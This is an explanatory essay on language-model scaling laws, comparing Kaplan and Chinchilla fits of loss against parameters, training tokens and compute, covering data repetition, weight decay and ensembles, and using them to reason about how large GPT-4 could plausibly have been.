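# Whether larger language models stay better under equal training conditions, and how large GPT-4 could plausibly have been

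## Parameters, training data and computation

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on a large body of writing, and it can then answer questions, translate or write programs by predicting one piece after another. OpenAI built a well-known early series of these models under the name GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer"), and each was largely a bigger version of the one before. GPT-1, from 2018, had 117 million parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, about 13 times as many, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as a direct scale-up of GPT-1. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) introduced it as ten times larger than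 any earlier model of its kind.

It was then unclear whether larger models would continue to outperform smaller ones trained the same way, or whether the benefits of increasing size had begun to diminish. It was also unclear how many parameters GPT-4 would have. Another 117-fold increase would have given it about 20 trillion.

Researchers disagreed about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. Shortly before GPT-3, one group compared two record-setting models, one about twice the size of the other, on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The larger model did only 1.5% better, and the group concluded that making models orders of magnitude larger was not the way to make progress. Brown and colleagues cited this argument and disagreed, because GPT-3 had just beaten the record on the same test by 8 percentage points. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and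 Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several researchers also expected the gains to continue in models much larger than GPT-3.

The essayist Gwern Branwen stated the boldest version of that expectation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He argued that once researchers have a network design that scales, they need only train larger and larger networks, with enough data and computation, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge without a new invention for each ability. He had suspected that the gains would fade at around 100 billion parameters, but after GPT-3 he thought it "both possible and useful" to go on to trillions.

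### Model size and training tokens

"Model size" means the number of parameters, written N. Most parameters are entries in large tables of numbers (matrices), which are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text, multiplies it by the matrices and passes a new list to the next layer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts the parameters in a standard design as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the list's length. GPT-3 has 96 layers and lists of 12,288 numbers, which gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion. The table that converts text into such lists accounts for most of the remaining parameters.

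Within reasonable limits, N is a fair summary of how big a model is, even though models with the same N can be deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Kaplan and colleagues held N fixed and varied the shape. They found that changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected how well the model predicted.

Training text is split into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Models of this period had a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In the collection that Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The number of tokens a model processes in training, counting repeats, is written D. GPT-3's D was 300 billion, drawn from a collection of about 500 billion tokens. Its training covered less than half of the filtered web pages, which made up most of the collection, but went through Wikipedia more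 than three times.

### Training compute

Training compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The unit is the FLOP, for "floating-point operation", such as one addition or one multiplication. For an ordinary model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To make its prediction, the network multiplies the parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as making the prediction, so it adds about four.

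GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Branwen's essay gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for the same model. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so his figure comes to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula leaves out some operations, chiefly those that grow with the length of the passage the model processes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues counted all the operations for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their totals ranged from 1% below the formula's estimate to 10% above it.

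All this holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so its compute depends on that smaller number.

The formula connects the two questions. For a fixed C, a developer has to trade N against D, so a model with more parameters must be trained on fewer tokens. Forecasting GPT-4's size therefore required estimating both how much OpenAI would spend and how it would divide the computation between parameters and data.

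### Loss and scaling laws

Language models can be compared by their loss, which measures how well they predict text. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model's loss is the average over a large amount of text it has not trained on, and lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2.0 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is about 13.5%.

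A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from N, D or C. It is a much narrower claim than Branwen's hypothesis because it covers only the average error of prediction, not what a model with that error can do. In Kaplan and colleagues' simplest scaling law, which covers models with more text than they can use, every doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. They also found that returns diminish if N grows while D stays fixed, or the reverse, so a useful formula has to include both.

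Hoffmann and colleagues, at the laboratory DeepMind, proposed this one:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

They fitted it to more than 400 training runs and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A later replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the fit. These are often called the Chinchilla constants, after a model the same team trained.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. No amount of training removes it. The term A / N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, N, even with perfect training. Increasing N tenfold divides this penalty by about 2.2. The term B / D^β is the penalty for training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Training on ten times as many tokens divides it by about 1.9.

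For GPT-3 the sum is

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00.

The penalty for limited training is four times the penalty for limited size. On these constants, a GPT-4 with 20 trillion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-3, would have reached a loss of 1.95 if trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Even an infinitely large model would have reached only 1.94. A model the size of GPT-3 trained on ten times the text would have reached 1.88 with less than a tenth of the larger model's compute. Nobody could have made this calculation in 2020 because the formula came two years later, which is why forecasts from before and after it differ.

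The value of 2.00 was calculated for DeepMind's mixture of text and its tokenizer. Branwen, using a formula from OpenAI, put GPT-3's loss at about 1.73. Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text with the same tokens, because a different set of tokens changes the scale, so the two numbers do not contradict each other.

### Three meanings of equal training conditions

"Trained the same way" can mean at least three different things, and whether larger models stay better depends on which one is meant.

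Equal training conditions can mean that both models process the same tokens, though the larger one takes more computation to train. The last term in the formula is then identical for both, and the larger model has the smaller size penalty, so under the formula it must perform better. This follows from how Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the formula, and only experiments can show whether real models behave this way.

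Equal training conditions can mean the same training compute. The number of parameters times the number of training tokens (N × D) is then fixed, so a model one-tenth the size trains on ten times as much text. The smaller size makes the model worse and the extra text makes it better. Which effect is larger depends on the two models' parameter counts and amounts of training text.

Equal conditions can also refer to the computation needed to use a finished model. This takes only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token for a dense model with N parameters, so two dense models of different sizes never need the same computation per token. One can instead fix the required quality and compare how much computation each model needs, or fix the total computation for training and use and compare quality. A company that serves millions of people may care more about the cost of running a model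 than the cost of training it.

Three sizes that Brown and colleagues actually trained make the difference concrete. The losses and token counts below are arithmetic from the published constants.

| | 175 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 300 billion tokens each | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.19 |
| Loss with 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP of training each | 2.00 | 1.96 | 2.02 |
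| Tokens needed to equal GPT-3's loss | 0.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | about 50 trillion |
| Training compute needed for that | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | about 8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Operations per token in use | 350 billion | 26 billion | 5.4 billion |

When the models are trained on the same amount of text, larger ones perform better. With equal training compute, the 13-billion-parameter model outperforms GPT-3 because it can process about 4 trillion tokens. The 2.7-billion-parameter model still falls slightly short of GPT-3, because even 19 trillion tokens cannot make up for its small size.

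GPT-3 beats the 2.7-billion-parameter model when both are trained on equal text or with equal compute, but the smaller model can match GPT-3 with less total compute if people use it enough. To equal GPT-3, it would need about two and a half times GPT-3's training compute. It would then use one sixty-fifth as much compute for each token it processed, so the savings would offset the extra training after roughly 1.5 trillion tokens of use.

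These figures are illustrative. The training runs behind the formula stopped at about 500 billion tokens, so a prediction for 50 trillion extrapolates a hundredfold and assumes that enough fresh text of the same quality exists. Still, training a smaller model on more tokens is common practice. Researchers call a model compute-optimal when its split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, and overtrained when it uses well over that number of tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers deliberately overtraining to get a small model that is cheap to run.

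## Larger models trained on the same data

In principle, a larger network's best possible parameter settings are at least as good as a smaller network's, because the larger network can reproduce the smaller one. If we copy a trained model with 13 billion parameters into part of a network ten times the size and set every other parameter to zero, the large network can make the same predictions. Each layer adds its output to the list of numbers passing through the network, so an extra layer full of zeros changes nothing, and extra zeros in a longer list add nothing to any sum. The larger size does cause some rescaling inside the layers, but adjusting the copied parameters can compensate for it.

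But this only concerns the best possible parameter values, which training may not find. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps, and badly sized steps can leave a large network worse than a small one. A model's errors on training text and new text stay close if it sees each training passage only once, because it predicts the passage before learning from it. If the same passages are repeated many times, a large network can memorise them, and its predictions on new text may suffer.

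Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models always to do better if researchers train all of them the same way and stop each one when its loss on unseen text stops falling. But they found exceptions in their own experiments when training text was scarce.

### Why loss falls as a power of size

The copying argument gives the direction of size's effect but not its amount. Under the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in N divides the size penalty by the same factor, and there are several theories of why. One treats text prediction as many separate skills, or "quanta", such as closing a bracket, matching a verb to its subject, or finishing the chorus of a little-known song. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on this theory and credits it to Michaud.

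Suppose that the k-th most common skill comes into play with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that a network learns the commonest skills first. If it has room for n skills, the loss from those it lacks is proportional to

1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ 1/(α × n^α).

If the number of skills a model learns, n, grows in proportion to its parameter count, N, the size penalty is a constant divided by N^α, as in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. With their α of 0.34, the thousandth skill would come up about 10,000 times less often than the first. Returns diminish because additional parameters go to skills that are needed less often.

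The same reasoning predicts the data exponent. A skill has to appear some minimum number of times before a network can learn it, so the number of skills that D tokens can teach grows as D^(1/(1+α)). The data penalty then falls as a power of D, with exponent α/(1+α). For α = 0.34 this is 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. Other measurements agree less well, because the account always makes the data exponent smaller than the size exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size, and Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted 0.43 for data and 0.30 for size. The account also derives its power law from an assumed power law in skill frequencies. It is a plausible explanation of how such laws arise, but it does not fix their constants.

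The loss formula may be wrong about how model size and data interact. It adds separate penalties for limited size and limited data, so extra parameters help by the same amount whether text is plentiful or scarce. But if a network has room for more skills than its training text can teach, further parameters should do nothing. Xu and colleagues tested this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and between 100 and 400 million distinct tokens. Cutting the text hurt the larger models more, so the advantage of size shrank. A formula in which the scarcer of size and data limits the loss fit their results better. Their models went over the same text repeatedly, so the result may not carry over to a single pass through fresh text.

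### Double descent

Extra parameters can make a model worse, as in a well-known pattern from statistics called double descent. When models of increasing size are each trained to fit the same noisy examples as closely as they can, their error on new examples often falls, climbs to a peak, and then falls again. The peak comes where a model has just enough parameters to match every training example exactly. Essentially only one setting of the parameters does so, and its predictions have to swing wildly between the examples to match them all. A larger model has many settings that match every example, and training tends to end at a smoother one.

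Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analyzed the peak in a simplified model with N adjustable numbers and P training examples. When N equals P, the expected error on new examples eventually grows as the square root of the training time, even if the examples contain no noise. At any other fixed ratio of N to P, this growth does not continue.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in the simple models theorists can analyse, the peak disappears if one tunes the regularisation for each model size, and larger models are then always better. Regularisation is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Double descent also requires a model to come close to matching its training examples. GPT-3 processed most of its text at most once, so double descent is a poor guide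 to models trained that way.

### What the experiments held fixed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. The training text, WebText2, came from 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to, and a minimum score served as a rough quality filter. By default, each model trained for 250,000 steps, using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens at each step. That is about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the text. Even so, the researchers saw no overfitting, except possibly in their largest models.

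Loss fell as N to the power −0.076, or about 5% for each doubling of model size. Larger models also did better on books and Wikipedia, with nearly the same exponent, although they had trained only on WebText2. The 0.076 is much smaller than the 0.34 of Hoffmann and colleagues partly because the earlier formula has no separate term for the loss that no model can remove.

The larger models also learned more from each token. Under the formula Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their training curves, a model with 100 million parameters needs 4.8 times as many steps as one with a billion to reach a loss of 3.0. At the same batch size, the larger model therefore needs about a fifth of the text. But each token takes ten times as much computation in the larger model, so it uses about twice as much computation in total.

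The team then cut the collection down in stages, to as little as 22 million tokens. On the smaller subsets, larger models stopped improving and began to overfit. To keep this harm within about 0.02, the variation they saw between repeated runs, they estimated that a model needs at least

5,000 × N^0.74 tokens,

or roughly five times the text for eight times the parameters. By this rule GPT-3 would have needed about a trillion distinct tokens, and a GPT-4 with 20 trillion parameters about 35 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The researchers also warned that they had not adjusted their regularisation as they varied size and data, and later work has shown how much that matters.

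GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, starting at 125 million parameters. Each processed 300 billion tokens, so the series directly compares models across a 1,400-fold range of sizes on equal data. The forecasting essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* puts the loss of the fourth-smallest model, which is close to GPT-2 in size, at about 2.2. Branwen estimated 1.73 for the largest, a gap of about 0.5. The Chinchilla constants imply a gap of only about 0.25 between these two sizes, so they may understate how much the larger size reduced loss on GPT-3's text. The comparison is rough, since 1.73 comes from a fitted curve and the two formulas describe different text and tokens.

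Models trained on the same number of tokens may still process them in different orders. Pythia, a set of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, removes this difference. Its eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order, so researchers can compare a small and a large model at any point in training where both have processed exactly the same text. Order can matter a good deal when text repeats. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) kept all the counts the same but replayed each portion of the text several times before going on to the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a measure that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens.

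The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, also needs to suit the model's size. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 with a tenth of the rate they used for their smallest model. A wide layer adds up more terms than a narrow one, so if every parameter moves by the same amount, the wide layer's output changes more. A rate that suits a narrow network can therefore be too high for a wide one. An experimenter who uses one rate for all sizes may see the large models do badly and blame their size.

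A 2021 method called µP ("maximal update parametrization") deals with this by rescaling the learning rate and the parameters' starting values according to the model's width. Researchers can then tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, note that µP does not cover weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Later proposals for weight decay contradict one another. µP therefore helps researchers avoid mistaking the effect of a bad learning rate for an effect of size, but they could still make that mistake with weight decay.

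### What ten times the parameters would have added to GPT-3

Larger models did better wherever text was ample, but the gain can be very small. On the Chinchilla constants, ten times GPT-3's parameters on the same 300 billion tokens would cut the size penalty from 0.06 to 0.03 and leave the data penalty alone:

1.69 + 0.03 + 0.25 = 1.97.

That loss is about halfway between GPT-3's 2.00 and the limit of 1.94 for unlimited parameters. The larger model would be only slightly better, with the average probability (geometric mean) it gives to the correct token rising from 13.5% to 14.0%. Unlimited parameters would raise it to 14.4% at most.

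The table repeats the calculation with two other published fits to show how far the result depends on one disputed set of constants. Only the differences within a row are meaningful.

| Fit | 175 billion parameters | 1.75 trillion | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1.99 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.52 |

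Lovelace and colleagues fitted models of up to about a billion parameters and 6 billion tokens, so their row is a long extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues defined D as the size of a dataset that a model may train on more than once, so their row is also approximate. Still, every fit gives a limit that increasing model size alone could not pass, and in each case the limit is close.

The last row helps explain the forecasts of 2020. The formula available then predicted that a tenfold increase in parameters would lower the loss by 0.10, three times the reduction given by the Chinchilla constants. This made a far larger GPT-4 trained on much the same text look more worthwhile.

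### When the text runs short and repeats

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again, and each full pass is called an epoch. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that text on the web grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for training quadruples, so repetition is likely to become more common.

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* assumed, based on arguments common after GPT-3, that models beyond about a trillion parameters would learn all they could from a passage the first time and overfit if they were trained on it again. Experiments since then do not support a fixed threshold. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to four epochs was nearly as useful as training on the same amount of fresh text. Chai and Xiong broadly confirmed this for the second epoch, finding that its tokens were worth between 87% and 102% as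 much as fresh ones. The value of later epochs depended on the number of training tokens per parameter.

What matters is the number of parameters relative to the distinct text. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and found that they could describe the damage by adding one term to the usual loss formula:

P × R × N / U.

R is the number of epochs after the first, U is the number of distinct tokens, and P is a constant. With a single epoch, R is zero, so the term is zero. When data is repeated, the term grows in proportion to N while the benefit of extra parameters keeps shrinking, so beyond some size a larger model becomes worse.

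Their constants give a rough estimate of the model size at which that happens. With 200 million distinct tokens, four epochs and the usual weight decay of 0.1, the loss is lowest at about 470 million parameters, and any larger model does worse. With weight decay ten times as strong, P falls by about 70% and the turning point moves to about 1.3 billion. A more elaborate version of their formula, with four constants in the added term, gives 620 million and 1.3 billion. Stronger regularisation therefore lets larger models stay better up to a greater size, but it gave higher loss whenever none of the text was repeated.

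These turning points apply to a fixed number of epochs, but a large model can be trained for fewer. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion distinct tokens and found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of distinct text in proportion to model size, the best number hardly changed.

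Larger models eventually stopped helping even when the number of epochs could be chosen freely. From a separate set of runs, Chai and Xiong calculated that half a billion distinct tokens can support a model of at most 164 million parameters, trained for 5.3 epochs. Within the range they studied, a larger model or more epochs raised the loss. However, they used the same training recipe throughout, without stronger regularisation for larger models.

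Kim and colleagues did, and came to a very different conclusion on even less text. They had 200 million tokens and four model sizes. With the usual weight decay, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, although they had tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each. They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, some 30 times the usual setting, and the order of the models came right again. Larger was now better at every step, and the loss followed

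3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

with N in billions.

So the largest model failed under the usual recipe because of how it was trained, and the limit that Chai and Xiong calculated depends at least partly on their recipe. But the restored advantage of larger models soon becomes small. Under the fitted formula, the model with 1.4 billion parameters has a loss of about 3.47, and no larger model could lower that by more than 0.04. The estimated limit varied by up to 0.02 between repeated runs.

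It is less clear whether developers can keep up this tuning as models grow. Searching for the best settings is practical for small models but not for very large ones, so developers need a rule for choosing them. Baron and colleagues derived one from many small runs. It multiplies weight decay by about 2.5 for every tenfold increase in parameters and by about 4.6 for every tenfold increase in epochs. On 100 million tokens, this lowered the loss and delayed the point at which more computation began to raise it. At the largest compute budgets, though, the loss still began to rise. They suspect that they extrapolated too far beyond the model sizes and numbers of epochs on which they had fitted the rule.

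Other changes to training also help. Xu and colleagues added a second task, predicting the next token with some earlier tokens hidden at random. In models trained on 100 million distinct tokens with strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by a further 0.006 for the smallest and about 0.03 for the two largest. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that better settings, including smaller batches, moved the best stopping point from epoch 20 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from epoch 112 to 240 for one with 153 million, though the larger model still had to stop much sooner.

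When text is scarce, extra parameters may be better used to train several models of the same size than one larger model. The models are trained separately from different random starting points, and their outputs are averaged. Averaging such an ensemble partly cancels the peculiarities each model has picked up. Yang and colleagues found that four small models together had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide, with the same number of epochs and an equal product of parameters and training tokens. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three models of 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, which they had estimated as the limit for a single model of any size. Baron and colleagues calculated the best use of a growing computing budget on fixed text. The model size and number of epochs soon levelled off, and further computation went mainly into adding models to the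 ensemble.

An ensemble is in one sense a larger model, because it stores and uses the parameters of all its members. Kim and colleagues then showed that the final model does not need all those parameters. They trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, and its loss was also below the 3.43 limit. A network of that size can therefore represent a better solution than ordinary training found for it, or would probably find for a much larger network, on the same 200 million tokens.

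## Larger models trained with the same amount of computation

When training compute is fixed, a larger model is trained on less text. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models can't make good use of all their text and very large ones get hardly any training. Any model above the best size has a higher loss.

The table applies the Chinchilla constants to GPT-3's training compute, 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Every row uses the same amount of computation.

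| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19 trillion | 0.25 | 0.08 | 2.02 |
| 13 billion | 4.0 trillion | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.96 |
| 25 billion | 2.1 trillion | 0.12 | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 1.75 trillion | 30 billion | 0.03 | 0.48 | 2.20 |

With these constants, the best size is about 25 billion parameters, a seventh of GPT-3's. A model ten times the size of GPT-3 would do worse than one with 2.7 billion parameters. The constants are disputed, but not the finding that loss falls as size increases, reaches a minimum and then rises. Researchers had to find out where the minimum lies and how it moves as compute grows.

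### Kaplan's allocation rule

Kaplan and colleagues gave the first influential answer in 2020. They found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is the amount of training compute. With a thousand times the compute, a developer following this rule would train a model about 155 times larger on only 6.5 times as much text.

Because larger models had been found to learn more from each token, they reasoned that training a small model until it stops improving wastes compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." They calculated that a developer should train a larger model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, this reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less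 compute.

They also saw that the rule could not hold forever. Under the rule, the amount of training text grows with compute as C^0.27, but they estimated that the amount needed to avoid overfitting grows as C^0.54. If both trends continued, the loss they predicted from compute would fall below what the amount of text allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the central estimate was less than three times its compute.

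Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, credit the rule with influencing the size of GPT-3 and several later models. OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly. For GPT-3's compute, the rule's constants give between 300 and 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, so GPT-3 was smaller and trained on more text than the rule implied. The models that followed were larger but trained on little or no more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

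### Three ways of finding the best size

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used their 400 training runs to estimate the best size by three methods.

In one method, the researchers trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, for different lengths of time, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. For each run, they plotted a smoothed curve of loss against compute spent. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss, how large its model was and how many tokens it had processed. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

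A more direct method was to fix the compute and vary the model size, which produces what researchers call isoFLOP, or equal-compute, curves. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, on just enough tokens to use up the budget, and compared only the final losses. At 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, for instance, a model with 1 billion parameters gets 500 billion tokens and one with 16 billion gets about 31 billion.

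For each budget, the team plotted these final losses against model size on a logarithmic scale. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had processed too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each set of points to estimate the best size. At the largest budget, that was roughly 5 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens. A power law fitted to the estimates from all nine budgets had the best size growing as C^0.49 and the number of tokens as C^0.51, where C is the compute budget.

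Equal-compute curves show the minimum directly in the data, without assuming a formula for the loss. But each curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so small random variations in loss can move the apparent minimum a long way. Fitting a parabola is also only an approximation. Under the loss formula, one side of the curve is steeper than the other unless α and β are equal, so the fitted minimum can be slightly off. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of the difficulties of estimating scaling laws, cites work by Czech and colleagues from the same year on systematic biases in these parabola fits.

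In the remaining method, the researchers fitted the loss formula to the final losses of all the runs and solved it for the best model size. They found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.46 and the best number of tokens as C^0.54, where C is the training compute.

All three results differ sharply from Kaplan's. They imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should roughly triple. The training-curve method gave an optimum of about 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 21 trillion for one with a trillion, which is the source of the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. By the same estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should have processed 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as it did.

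Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two rules at 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan's rule gave a best size of 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gave 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They also drew equal-compute curves for two other datasets and found that the best size grew as C^0.50 for a different collection of web text and as C^0.53 for computer code.

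### Gopher and Chinchilla

The larger test used Gopher's training compute. For that budget, the training-curve method gave a best size of 67 billion parameters and the fitted formula gave 40 billion. The team chose a size near the upper end of this range and trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much text. The formula 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the budgets were close but perhaps not identical.

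Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of writing. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 25% for random guessing. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also did better than Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests given to both, although Megatron-Turing NLG was larger and had been trained with nearly 50% more compute.

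This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for the amount of computation used to train it, but it is a single comparison between two large models. Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in other ways. The researchers used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different set of tokens and a somewhat different mixture of text, and they kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. Some of the 7.6 points probably came from these changes. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which was more likely to include some of the test material. The researchers therefore put less weight on the text-prediction results than on MMLU, where they thought this was less of a concern.

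### Deriving the best size from the loss formula

The best size follows from the loss formula with a little calculus. With compute fixed, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

At the minimum, a small change in N makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

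The left side is α times the size penalty and the right side is β times the data penalty. If N rises by 1%, the size penalty falls by about α%, but D has to fall by 1% to keep compute fixed, which raises the data penalty by about β%. At the best size, the fall in one penalty equals the rise in the other. The model is too small for its compute if the left side is larger, and too big if the right side is. For GPT-3, the left side is 0.34 × 0.061, or 0.021, and the right side is 0.28 × 0.251, or 0.070, so on these constants GPT-3 was much too big.

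Solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), where the exponent is 0.28/0.62, or about 0.45, and the number of training tokens grows as C^0.55. If α and β were equal, parameters and tokens would grow at the same rate.

Suppose OpenAI had wanted to spend ten times GPT-3's compute on its successor. As in the earlier example, ten times the parameters on the same text would give a loss of 1.97. With GPT-3's size and ten times the text, it would be

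1.69 + 0.06 + 0.13 = 1.88.

Both options use 3.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the extra text lowers the loss by 0.12, while the extra parameters lower it by only 0.03. With these constants, the best split is 69 billion parameters and 7.6 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.875, barely below the 175-billion-parameter model's 1.883.

However, that split has about 110 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20, so the published formula is inconsistent with the model it was supposed to support.

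### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's result on the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and a model ends up with a higher loss if its run stops long before the rate has finished falling. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule of about 131 billion tokens for all their models and treated losses from partway through it as the results of shorter runs. Hoffmann's team argued that these losses were higher than necessary and so understated what a model can learn from less text.

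Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated Kaplan's setup and then corrected it one step at a time. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text. Each row keeps the corrections above it, but the last row also goes back to a constant learning rate.

| Change to the setup | Best size grows as | Best tokens per parameter, across all budgets |
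|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | C^0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | C^0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | C^0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | C^0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | C^0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The imitation's result is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured directly. They got 0.73 by adjusting for batches that were too large in some runs.

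The last layer turns the network's final list of numbers into a score for each of the 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left it out when they counted parameters and compute. This matters little in a large model, but in the smallest ones the last layer accounted for roughly 90% of the computation. Leaving it out made these models look much smaller and less compute-intensive than they were, which made the best model size appear to grow more steeply with compute than it does.

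Warm-up is the first part of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. For a small model, this was sometimes longer than the best length for the whole training run. Such a model had to process extra tokens just to finish warm-up, so with a small compute budget, the best choice seemed to be a small model trained on a lot of text. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

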